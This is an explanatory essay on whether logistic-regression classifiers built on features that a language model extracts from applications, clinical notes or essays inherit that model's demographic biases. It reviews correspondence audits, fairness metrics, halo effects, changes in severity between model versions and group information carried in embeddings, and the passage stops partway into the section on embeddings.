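# Does a simple classifier trained on features extracted by a language model inherit the model's biases?

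## What the two-stage pipeline is and what it means to inherit bias

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a vast body of text and can summarise, score or answer questions about new text. Employers, lenders, hospitals and universities can use one to process the applications, letters and case notes that contain much of what they know about people. If the model makes a decision directly, the grounds for that decision are hard to inspect, so many designers split the job into two stages. The language model turns each document into features, which are numbers or categories that describe it, and a much simpler statistical model uses those features to make the decision.

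In experiments, language models have sometimes scored people differently when only a name or another sign of race or sex changed. In a two-stage pipeline, the simple classifier may keep those differences out of the decision, or it may pass them on in a form that looks neutral.

### From text to decision

The pipeline runs in one direction:

raw text → extractor → features → downstream classifier → decision

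The extractor is the language model. The downstream classifier is the simple model, most often logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A fitting procedure picks the weights whose predictions come closest to the labels, which are the known outcomes of past cases, such as who got hired or who repaid a loan. The classifier never receives the text, so it cannot check the features against it.

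Consider an employer with several hundred applications for one post. The extractor scores each application from 1 to 5 on relevant experience, clarity of writing and leadership. Fitting to the employer's past hiring decisions has produced weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that

score = 0.5 × experience + 0.3 × clarity + 0.2 × leadership

An applicant with scores of 4, 3 and 5 gets 2.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.9, and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. (Logistic regression would use an S-shaped curve to convert this sum to a probability, which doesn't change the order of the applicants.) The formula doesn't include sex, race or age. Whether its results are fair depends on whether a 3 for clarity means the same thing for every applicant, and on why past decisions led to a weight of 0.5 for experience.

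The three scores are named features, which means each has a stated meaning. The written list of them is the rubric. The other main kind of feature is the embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that together represent a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists, but no single entry has a stated meaning. A reader can therefore interpret a weight of 0.3 on clarity of writing but not the same weight on the 212th entry of an embedding.

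Using readable features can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) reported that a far smaller number of named features performed similarly to SciBERT, an embedding model for scientific text. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2025) gave somewhat weaker results in a later talk of the same title. Named features alone predicted whether papers on coronaviruses would be highly cited with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for SciBERT embeddings. For predicting experts' grades of Czech research papers, the accuracies were 35.5% and 40.8%.

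Some systems mix the two kinds. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, had a language model write a rubric for health records and reorganise each record to fit it. They then embedded each reorganised record and trained a logistic regression on the embeddings. A doctor can read the rubric, but the regression's weights still apply to the unnamed numbers in the embedding.

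### Who writes the rubric

Either experts or the language model can choose the features. Balek and colleagues describe both approaches. In the first, users pick features based on their knowledge of the field (such as rigor, novelty and replicability for research papers), and the language model only fills in the values. In the second, the model receives a description of the dataset and 40 sample rows, then proposes about 20 features and the prompts for scoring them. *ClinStructor* (2025), a system for predicting deaths in intensive care, automates more of the process. A language model proposed 20 candidate features for each of 1,000 hospital admission notes. The system then reduced the 20,000 candidates to 50 questions by clustering and ranked the questions using importance scores from the model.

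The idea of making a model base its predictions only on human-readable concepts comes from earlier work in image recognition, where people had to label the concepts by hand. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) applied it to text in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, using ChatGPT instead of experts to list the concepts and a linear layer to make the final prediction.

There is some evidence that automatic rubrics predict about as well as expert ones. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) compared the two at predicting whether prostate cancer would recur within five years. Features created by clinicians reached an AUC of 0.771, and features from an unsupervised group of language-model agents reached 0.761. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing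 gives 0.5.) With 147 patients and error margins of about 0.04, the study could not have detected a modest difference. It also measured accuracy, not bias. When the language model writes the rubric, its assumptions affect both what is asked about a person and the answers.

### Where such pipelines appear

The most fully documented cases come from medicine. In *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would die or need a ventilator again within seven days of coming off one. They defined 15 features, such as cough strength and quantity of sputum, from the medical literature and the advice of lung specialists. A small open language model classified each note on these features, and logistic regression combined the usable ones with vital signs and laboratory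 values. Adding the features from the notes raised the AUC of the best models by 1.9 points. A weak cough was coded as −1, a strong cough as +1, and a cough of unrecorded strength as 0. Only 11% of patients had any mention of cough strength. If staff document some groups of patients less thoroughly than others, the features will carry that bias even if the language model classifies every note correctly.

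UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes a hiring prototype at the United Nations University. A language model extracts which skills a CV shows and which are missing, and ordinary code then computes the score using fixed formulas that were written by hand rather than fitted to labels. The university does not use the prototype for real hiring and lists the study of bias as future work. Yuksel et al. (2026) present a hiring framework with rubric-based assessment as transparent and auditable, although a language model also ranks the candidates. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had language models score applications to a master's program on 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant.

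Some features used in lending are more adventurous. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT inferred borrowers' "big five" personality traits from their loan descriptions, and classifiers then used those traits alongside the financial data. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested a pipeline of yes/no features on credit risk and other tasks in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*.

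In Balek and colleagues' automatic workflow, the proposed features for detecting hate speech included racial slurs, violent language and any mention of ethnic groups. Mentioning an ethnic group is plausible evidence of hate speech, but people also mention their own ethnic group when they write about themselves.

The same design scores essays and the output of other AI systems. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) splits an overall verdict on an essay into named scores that add up to it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade AI responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion of a rubric, then used logistic regression on the grades to predict which of two responses people preferred. Most of these systems are research prototypes or studies of past records, so they are better evidence of what designers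 propose than of what is in daily use.

### Three tests of fairness that can disagree

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, parity holds no matter which 30 are chosen from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a system can therefore pass by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Parity also rules out a perfectly accurate system when the outcome it predicts occurs at different rates in the two groups.

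They proposed equalized odds instead. Write Ŷ for the decision, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. Parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

while equalized odds makes the comparison separately among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 1, this is the true-positive rate, the share of qualified people who get a yes. When y = 0, it is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified people who get a yes. Suppose 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. An employer who interviews 40 of the 50 and 16 of the 20 has a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups.

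The correspondence test does not compare groups of real people at all. It changes only the cues to group membership in a file and measures how the result changes. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications twice, under two sets of names, and gets 90 interviews with one set and 78 with the other. The gap is 6 percentage points, and the applicants' qualifications cannot explain it, because they are the same applicants. Isley and colleagues write this as

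bias = E[ h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f)) ]

where X is a file, T rewrites it to present a man (m) or a woman (f), h is the score that the system gives, and E is the average over files. The method began as a way to test human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to fourteen language models, with 24,024 paired postings for each and a yes or no to a telephone interview as the outcome.

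The table shows three hypothetical systems. Each evaluates 100 applicants from group A, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom are qualified.

| System | Interviews (A / B) | True-positive rate (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) | Does swapping names change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate for both groups | 45 / 24 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | No |
| Infers group from the name and sets separate cut-offs to equalise interviews | 30 / 30 | 60% / 100% | 0% / 12.5% | Yes |
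| Ignores names but marks down a college that many in group B attended | 45 / 14 | 80% / 50% | 10% / 5% | No |

The equally accurate system fails demographic parity and passes the other two tests. The system with separate cut-offs passes only demographic parity. The system that marks down the college passes only the correspondence test, and a two-stage pipeline could easily do the same, since a rubric rarely includes the applicant's name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that group membership can influence an assessment through information the test doesn't change. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from real applications, language models could still infer the applicants' demographics accurately.

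Another weakness of correspondence tests is that their results can depend on how the auditor poses the question. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites experiments on charitable aid in which the same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side.

### Three sources of a gap

A difference in outcomes between groups can come from the extractor, from the labels or from the people and files themselves.

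Extractor bias is a systematic difference in the features the extractor assigns to people who differ only in group membership or in cues to it. In the hiring example, a biased extractor would give the same covering letter a 4 for clarity under one name and a 3 under another.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the labels and the quality they stand for. Isley and colleagues cite a well-known case, which involved no language model, in which an algorithm predicted future health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so even accurate predictions of spending misrepresented need. In the hiring example, label bias would arise if managers had long passed over good applicants from one group and the classifier were trained on those decisions.

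Real differences are those present in the data before any model processes it. For example, more applicants from one group may have held a job similar to the one they are applying for. A difference counts as real whatever its cause, including unequal access to good jobs.

We can't tell from a gap in rates which of these produced it. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate, from 1 to 5, the experience, professionalism, fit and overall quality of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top overall rating more often than White applicants. The pattern reversed when a rating of 4 or 5 counted as success, and nearly vanished when 3 or higher did. The estimates were imprecise, but even exact ones could not have distinguished a biased model from a pool in which some groups were better qualified. They therefore ran a correspondence test.

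Equalized odds misses a different kind of bias because it treats the labels as correct. Suppose 40 people in a group were good enough to hire and biased managers hired only 20 of them. A classifier that reproduces the managers' decisions exactly has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in every group, so it passes. Hardt and colleagues proved a more general limit on tests that use only the decision, the group and the recorded outcome. Such tests cannot distinguish between certain situations in which the three came to be related in different ways, even though people might consider one situation fairer than another.

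The sources of bias can be hard to tell apart even with full access to a system. Amazon built a hiring algorithm that penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and the usual explanation is biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues point out that unbiased records could have produced the same penalty. If the features omit a factor that matters for the job and correlates with sex, the fitting procedure will put weight on the remaining features that correlate with the omitted factor.

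### Isolation and laundering

The downstream classifier inherits the extractor's bias when changing only the cues to a person's group shifts the features enough to change the decision. Biased scores can also enter the training data and alter the classifier's weights. With label bias, the classifier learns a preference from the labels that the language model may never have had. The extractor supplies a proxy, a feature that is not group membership but carries information about it. An applicant could lose an interview either way, but replacing the language model would fix only the inherited bias.

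The isolation view is one of two competing expectations about what a simple second stage does. It holds that the language model's biases about groups cannot affect the decision, because the classifier receives only legitimate features and learns from data how much each should count. This requires two conditions. People of equal quality must get the same features on average whatever their group, and the labels must depend on those features in the same way true quality does. If both hold, and the features leave out nothing important, any remaining gap between groups comes from real differences. *ClinStructor* promises control over the attributes that enter a prediction, and Butler and colleagues promise "fully auditable decision logic". Isley and colleagues make the most careful case. They expect rubric scores to stay the same when a file's apparent gender changes, which is a testable form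 of the first condition. They concede that the second can fail, because if women do public service more often, labels biased against women may lead the classifier to give public service too little weight.

On the laundering view, the bias survives inside the features but looks like a neutral fact about the applicant. A lower clarity score, for example, does not look like a judgement about a name. The image goes back at least to Ceglowski (2016), *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, a short talk that predates these pipelines by years. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define the related idea of fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They showed that a search through simple lists of rules can find one that closely imitates an unfair model while appearing considerably fairer. Fairwashing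 in their sense is done deliberately to excuse an existing model, whereas laundering in a two-stage pipeline needs no such intent, only an extractor with a systematic error and a classifier that uses its output uncorrected. Butler and colleagues, whose system belongs on the isolation side, accept this part of the mechanism. They write that an extraction error goes directly into the feature matrix on which the classifier trains.

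We can test the two views by swapping the cues in a file and holding everything else fixed. Under the isolation view, neither the features nor the decision will change, while under the laundering view both will, even though the classifier's weights look reasonable. A single pipeline can fit both views if it blocks the effect of a first name but passes on the effect of a dialect.

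## When the language model scores similar people differently

The isolation view requires that people of equal quality get the same features on average, whatever their group. These averages often differ between groups, and the size and direction of the difference vary from one language model to another.

### Bias and random error

Every score contains some error. One way to break it down is

score = q + a + b(g) + e

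where q is the score that a careful and fair reader would give, a is the model's general leniency (or severity, if negative), b(g) is an amount that depends on the person's group g, and e is random error that averages zero. If b is the same for every group, the model may be harsh or erratic, but it does not favour anyone. If b differs between groups, the feature has differential measurement error, which is the form extractor bias takes in a named feature.

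Random error can be large. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o the same question about the same two business descriptions 100 times. The probability it gave to the first description ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. But random error shrinks when we average over many people. If the errors on a 5-point clarity score are typically around 0.5, their average over 1,000 applicants will be around 0.016. A gap of 0.2 in b, however, remains 0.2 no matter how many people apply. Scoring each file several times and taking the mean doesn't remove the gap either, since this reduces e but doesn't change a or b.

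A model can be highly accurate and still biased. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, point out that a model with 95% accuracy can still badly distort an analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study. Suppose an extractor gets a yes/no item wrong for 5 of 100 applicants, and all 5 are among the 20 applicants in group B. The error rate is then 25% for group B and zero for everyone else.

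The two copies of a file in a correspondence test share the same q and a, so the average difference between their scores estimates the difference in b. But b can depend on the file as well as the group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with racially distinctive names to the same résumés without names. One version of ChatGPT raised its rating only for Black names and only on an underqualified résumé, so an audit that used only strong résumés would have missed the effect.

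### Names and hiring decisions

The fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues shows most clearly how the direction of bias has changed. It used about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or distinctively White. Comparisons of men and women worked the same way. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model picked its most probable answer instead of sampling among several.

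GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in May 2023, approved White candidates for a telephone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. An earlier field experiment with human employers at 108 large firms found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with results for sex, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

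The table shows selected results. Positive numbers favour White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap significant at the 1% level. The last column shows the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions.

| Model | Release | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) | Black–White pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* | 5.8% |
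| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68* | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, first pushed models past neutrality and then closer to it. This fits OpenAI's models, which moved from favouring White names to favouring Black names and then to no clear gap. It fits the panel as a whole less well, since GLM-5.1 is the newest model and has one of the larger gaps. The evidence for the pattern before the reversal also comes from a single model. Still, most of the models in this panel do not mark down Black or female applicants.

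The last column shows differences that the average gaps hide. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions on 2,803 pairs, but 1,382 of these favoured the White candidate and 1,421 the Black candidate, so they nearly cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern symmetric instability and contrasts it with directional bias. Some of it may be noise, because a model does not always give the same output twice, even at temperature zero. A standard fairness audit will miss this pattern because group averages stay about equal, but it is still unfair to the individuals who would have got an interview under another name.

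The direction of the bias can also depend on the form of the question. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-3.5 score randomised résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. So GPT-3.5 slightly favoured women when it gave scores but men when it answered yes or no, although the two studies also used different résumés. We should be wary of applying the results of decision audits to extracted features.

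### Names and single scores

A yes-or-no audit tests the whole judgement at once, so it can't show whether the name affected the model's reading of a particular trait, such as experience or leadership. For a two-stage pipeline, we need audits of the individual scores that the extractor passes to the classifier, and fewer of these exist.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) comes close to testing this. Five models scored résumés under male and female names in a Japanese setting, giving 2,976 matched comparisons. Female-named candidates scored 0.16 points higher on the main measure and 0.14 points higher on a separate measure of fit with Japanese workplace culture. Four of the models clearly favored female names, GPT-4o most strongly, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. An employer might well include cultural fit in a rubric, and someone reading the final formula would have no reason to suspect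 that this score partly measured the candidate's sex.

The largest test of a single score comes from emergency medicine. Nurses in many emergency departments rate each patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models assign this rating to patient descriptions based on real hospital records, with invented first names added. It then swapped the patient's gender and name in 9,346 of the descriptions. The original and swapped versions received different ratings in 9.9% of pairs for the most stable model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and in 43.8% for the least stable, Nemotron-3-Super.

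Those figures mix bias with instability, and the direction of the changes helps to separate the two. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the female version got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash, close to 1 for two other models, and slightly below 1 (0.92) for Nemotron-3-Super, which had by far the most changes. Noise explains very little of the Gemini-3-Flash result, because repeating an identical request changed the rating only 0.4% of the time, against 11.7% for the swap. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made things worse in four of the five.

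DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged women in triage but favoured them for job interviews by 2.12 points in the fourteen-model audit. A model's gender bias can therefore change direction between tasks, and finding no bias in hiring is weak evidence about a medical rubric. The cue that triggers the bias also differs between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women less urgent ratings even when only the stated gender changed (a ratio of 1.57). Gemini-3-Flash did so only when the name and the stated gender changed together.

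Adding any name can change a score. In *FAIRE* (2025), adding male cues to human-resources résumés lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by 0.52 points, and adding female cues lowered them by 0.34. Most of the drop is common to both sexes, and the difference between them is only 0.18 points. If a pipeline receives some résumés with names and some without, the shared drop will matter too.

### Prestige and the surface of the writing

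Names are the easiest cue to test, but a famous employer, university or backer can also influence a score. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model to choose which of two businesses was more likely to succeed, and added one sentence naming a backer for one of them. The backer was Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, about whom the model probably had little information. Compared with Kazemi's name, either famous name shifted the choice by 12 to 13 percentage points.

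The experiment used a single pair of descriptions and 20 draws per condition, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. An investor might count backing from an experienced financier as evidence about a company's prospects, but that would not justify a different score for the clarity of its business plan.

In the same study, asking which business had the better-written description, instead of which was more likely to succeed, also moved the answer by 12 to 13 points, and rewording the question without changing its meaning moved it by up to 28. But a designer who settles on one wording applies it to every applicant, so its effect falls mostly into the general term a. Famous backers are unevenly distributed among applicants, and if one group has more of them, their effect falls into b.

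University prestige probably works the same way. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of simulated peer review in which the author's institution was the strongest source of bias, with clear penalties for manuscripts from less prestigious institutions. Prestige is also related to nationality. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of peer review, classed a foreign university as prestigious if it ranked in the world's top 100, which included Oxford and Peking but not Delhi or Mumbai. A score that rises with prestige in this sense will tend to be lower for graduates of Indian universities, even if the extractor doesn't score people with Indian names differently.

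The effects of dialect and second-language English are harder to assess, because changing either one changes the text. Indirect evidence suggests that they matter. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human graders on three collections of essays. The models were consistently harsher than people on traits such as grammar and conventions. On essays by learners of English, graded from 1 to 5 on six traits, even the model that agreed best with the human graders gave scores that averaged 0.66 points below theirs.

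A language model can grade grammar harshly without being biased against a group. If the rubric asks for standard grammar, even a fair grader will give lower scores to people who write in another dialect. The concern is that the model may exaggerate this penalty, or also lower their scores for traits unrelated to grammar. Comparing its scores with average human scores can suggest that it exaggerates the penalty, but doesn't show which groups are affected.

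### The halo effect

Research on human graders uses the term "halo effect" for cases where an overall impression moves several supposedly separate scores together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that the evidence for this effect goes back to Thorndike in 1920, and that it is the usual reason for advising graders to judge each criterion separately.

Language models have a related problem when they score a whole rubric in one request. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that gives the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria accompany it:

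M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

Here M is the model, c is the text, r is the criterion, and R and R′ are any two rubrics that contain r. If a model violates this, adding "leadership" to a rubric could change the scores for "clarity", and weights fitted to the old scores would no longer suit the new ones.

Halo could spread a single bias across several feature scores. Suppose a famous university improves the model's general impression of an applicant by 0.2 points. In the hiring formula from the previous section, raising clarity alone by 0.2 adds 0.06 to the total, while raising all three features by 0.2 adds the full 0.2. The Japanese study, in which female names raised two scores by similar amounts, is consistent with this but does not prove that a shared impression was the cause.

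Measuring halo takes care because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five criteria. The study's hypotheses and methods of analysis were registered before data collection began. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Halo appears when the parts of an essay's scores that these factors don't explain are high on all five criteria together, or low on all five. The average correlation between these unexplained parts was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49 across the twelve models.

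The models' correlations were higher than those of trained human graders, which averaged 0.15 on a set of English essays, but the essays, the criteria and the language all differed. When Sunkavalli had the models grade the English essays on the same criteria the people had used, the comparison reversed. On one set of essays the models' correlations ran from 0.07 to 0.36, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On another they ran from 0.27 to 0.58, against 0.53 and 0.59. So there is no credible evidence that the models have more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the second comparison was not part of the registered plan and the human figures changed a lot with the method of calculation.

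Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a simple change that seems to reduce the halo. When six of the less expensive models did this, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This test was also exploratory and used only 125 essays. Separate requests stop the model from seeing its other scores, but it still reads the whole file each time, including the name of the university.

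Some evidence suggests that halo does not come only from the format of the request. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on a Taiwanese test of English writing. They took good answers and had another language model worsen each along a single dimension, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each dimension, they averaged the difference between a base model's internal activity on the good and worsened versions to get a "direction". They then added a direction to the model's activity while it graded a worsened answer, a technique called steering, and measured the change in the overall score.

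Steering raised the score for five of the six dimensions, but it barely mattered whether the direction matched the fault. If the models had separate controls for grammar and vocabulary, steering along the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with bad grammar much more than steering along the vocabulary direction did. The matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more, about 2% of the effect. On the longer tasks the directions were partly distinct, so the models did represent some differences between the dimensions, but those differences had little influence on the score. The strongest direction was spelling and punctuation, which is discouraging for anyone whose written English is not standard.

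This evidence about extractors is suggestive but indirect. The models gave one overall score rather than one for each dimension, so the experiment can't show that a grammar score moves when vocabulary changes. The models were also small (at most about 10 billion parameters), and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones (a median correlation of 0.41). Huang and colleagues add that the shared control might simply reproduce the halo in human grading.

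### Severity and changes of version

Sunkavalli's largest finding was about severity, the general term a. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference scores. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. On the English essays, the models' spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Correlations with the human scores would not have revealed this, because constant differences don't affect a correlation. For all twelve models, these correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

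A language model that scores everyone equally harshly need not make a two-stage pipeline unfair. If it marks every applicant down by half a point on clarity, fitting the classifier will adjust the baseline to compensate. But the model's harshness can change after the classifier is fitted. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on average, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The three other updates in the study shifted scores by between 19 and 71 points. Since providers can change or withdraw a model at short notice, the classifier may end up applying old weights and an old cut-off to scores that now mean something different.

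Updating the language model can also create a gap between groups. If overseas candidates must apply by January and domestic candidates by April, and the provider updates the model in March, the two groups are scored by different standards. Swapping names within either version would not reveal the gap. Rescoring a fixed set of essays after each update would detect the shift, and calibrating against a sample of human scores can remove most of it.

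How harshly a model grades may also depend on the quality of the essay. Compared with human graders, the models were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones on two of the four sets of English essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where the pattern holds, a group with many excellent writers loses more on average than a group with few, even though the model treats equally good essays alike.

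### Facts and judgements

Some kinds of rubric items may be safer than others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "how much" items from "whether" items. A score for leadership is a "how much" item, while whether a CV lists a nursing licence is a "whether" item that anyone can check against the text. A name might have more influence on "how much" items, because they leave more room for interpretation.

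The best evidence that language models assess similar people differently comes from Nghiem and colleagues. They wrote 1,073 synthetic résumés and gave each one names typical of eight combinations of race and sex. Four models then produced nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. When the name changed, the factual content stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied more. On average, though, no two groups differed by as much as 0.01 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The variation was concentrated in a few extreme cases, especially among the open models.

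The conclusion is weakened because the evaluative sentence always came last. The three factual sentences before it became less stable from first to third, so some of the extra variation in the evaluative sentence may come from its position. A stronger test would be to ask the language model for years of experience and for leadership in separate requests, swap the names, and compare how often each answer changes.

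Clear rules for an item don't guarantee that a language model will score it fairly. Grammar has clearer rules than the quality of an argument, but in essay scoring, Kucia and colleagues found that the models departed from human graders more consistently on grammar. The human scores are an imperfect standard, though, and a departure from them doesn't by itself show a gap between groups.

A language model can also fail on factual items by leaving them blank. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested language models and traditional tools at inferring race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Claude Haiku looked accurate partly because it labelled only half of the voters. A traditional tool was even more accurate when limited to the half it was most confident about. When each voter got a single label, errors in the labels led every tool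 to understate the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%.

Inferring race from a name is an unusually difficult factual task, and most rubrics would not include it, but the same problem could arise with an ordinary item. If an extractor leaves "years of experience" blank more often for people with foreign job titles, the designer has to decide how to fill the blanks, and that decision will affect that group most. I expect checkable items to be less influenced by a person's name than other items, but more affected by gaps in the file.

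### Studies that compare accuracy across groups

Correspondence tests show whether a cue changes a score, but not which score was right. Another approach is to compare the model's scores with expert ratings of real people and check whether the errors differ by group. The results so far are mixed, and the samples are often small.

Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialLM*, tested three models on transcripts of visits to the doctor. Experts had rated three-minute segments for 20 social signals, such as the doctor's warmth and the patient's nervousness. The models' accuracy differed noticeably between White and non-White patients on several signals. The largest gaps, for whether the doctor seemed hurried or irritated, are hard to interpret because some signals never occurred in the visits with non-White patients. The gap for the patient's empathy is easier to interpret because the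 ratings had a similar distribution in both groups. The models detected empathy better in non-White patients, by 0.11 on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives 0.5.

The data came from 74 visits with White patients and only 17 with non-White patients, so a few unusual visits could have produced such a difference. The study also compared how often each model reported a signal in the two groups. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, had substantial disparities on six of the 20 signals, while the two smaller models had none. That doesn't make the smaller models a better choice, because their average accuracy was close to 0.5, and guessing would also produce similar rates in both groups.

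*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports the clearest null result. It compares GPT-oss-120b's labels for irony, sarcasm and hate speech with those of people from different groups. The model's error rates were mostly similar across groups. On hate speech, for example, they stayed between 15% and 23% for every group and prompt style. None of 21 statistical tests showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

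That study, however, compared groups of people who labelled the texts, not groups of people who wrote them. The model matched the judgements of, say, older and younger readers about equally well, but this doesn't show whether it treats older and younger writers equally, which is what an applicant would want to know.

The same paper found real differences between readers on other tasks. GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive people would find a set of Reddit comments were off by 25 to 28 percentage points for readers aged 50 and over, and by 8 to 14 points for readers aged 18 to 34. A model's score on a rubric item such as "professional tone" might likewise match younger readers' idea of professionalism more closely than older readers', regardless of who wrote the application.

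## Group membership hidden in text embeddings

An auditor can compare a named score, such as clarity or leadership, between two versions of the same application. The numbers in an embedding have no such names, so researchers test whether together they predict which group a person belongs to. The numbers usually predict gender, even with names and pronouns removed. The evidence on ethnicity is more mixed.

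### Why a good embedding reveals the group

An embedding reflects a text's content, so almost any difference between two texts can affect their embeddings. A résumé that lists netball and fluent Turkish differs in content from one that lists rugby and fluent Polish, and embeddings that didn't capture this difference would represent both résumés less well. Dialect should also affect the embedding, because it consists of vocabulary, spelling and grammar.

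In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models inferred ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés that contained only indirect cues, such as languages and hobbies. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. Removing these lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. They inferred gender mostly from leisure and extracurricular activities. The experiment tested models reading the text, not embeddings, but it shows how much group information an embedding model can receive from an anonymised résumé.

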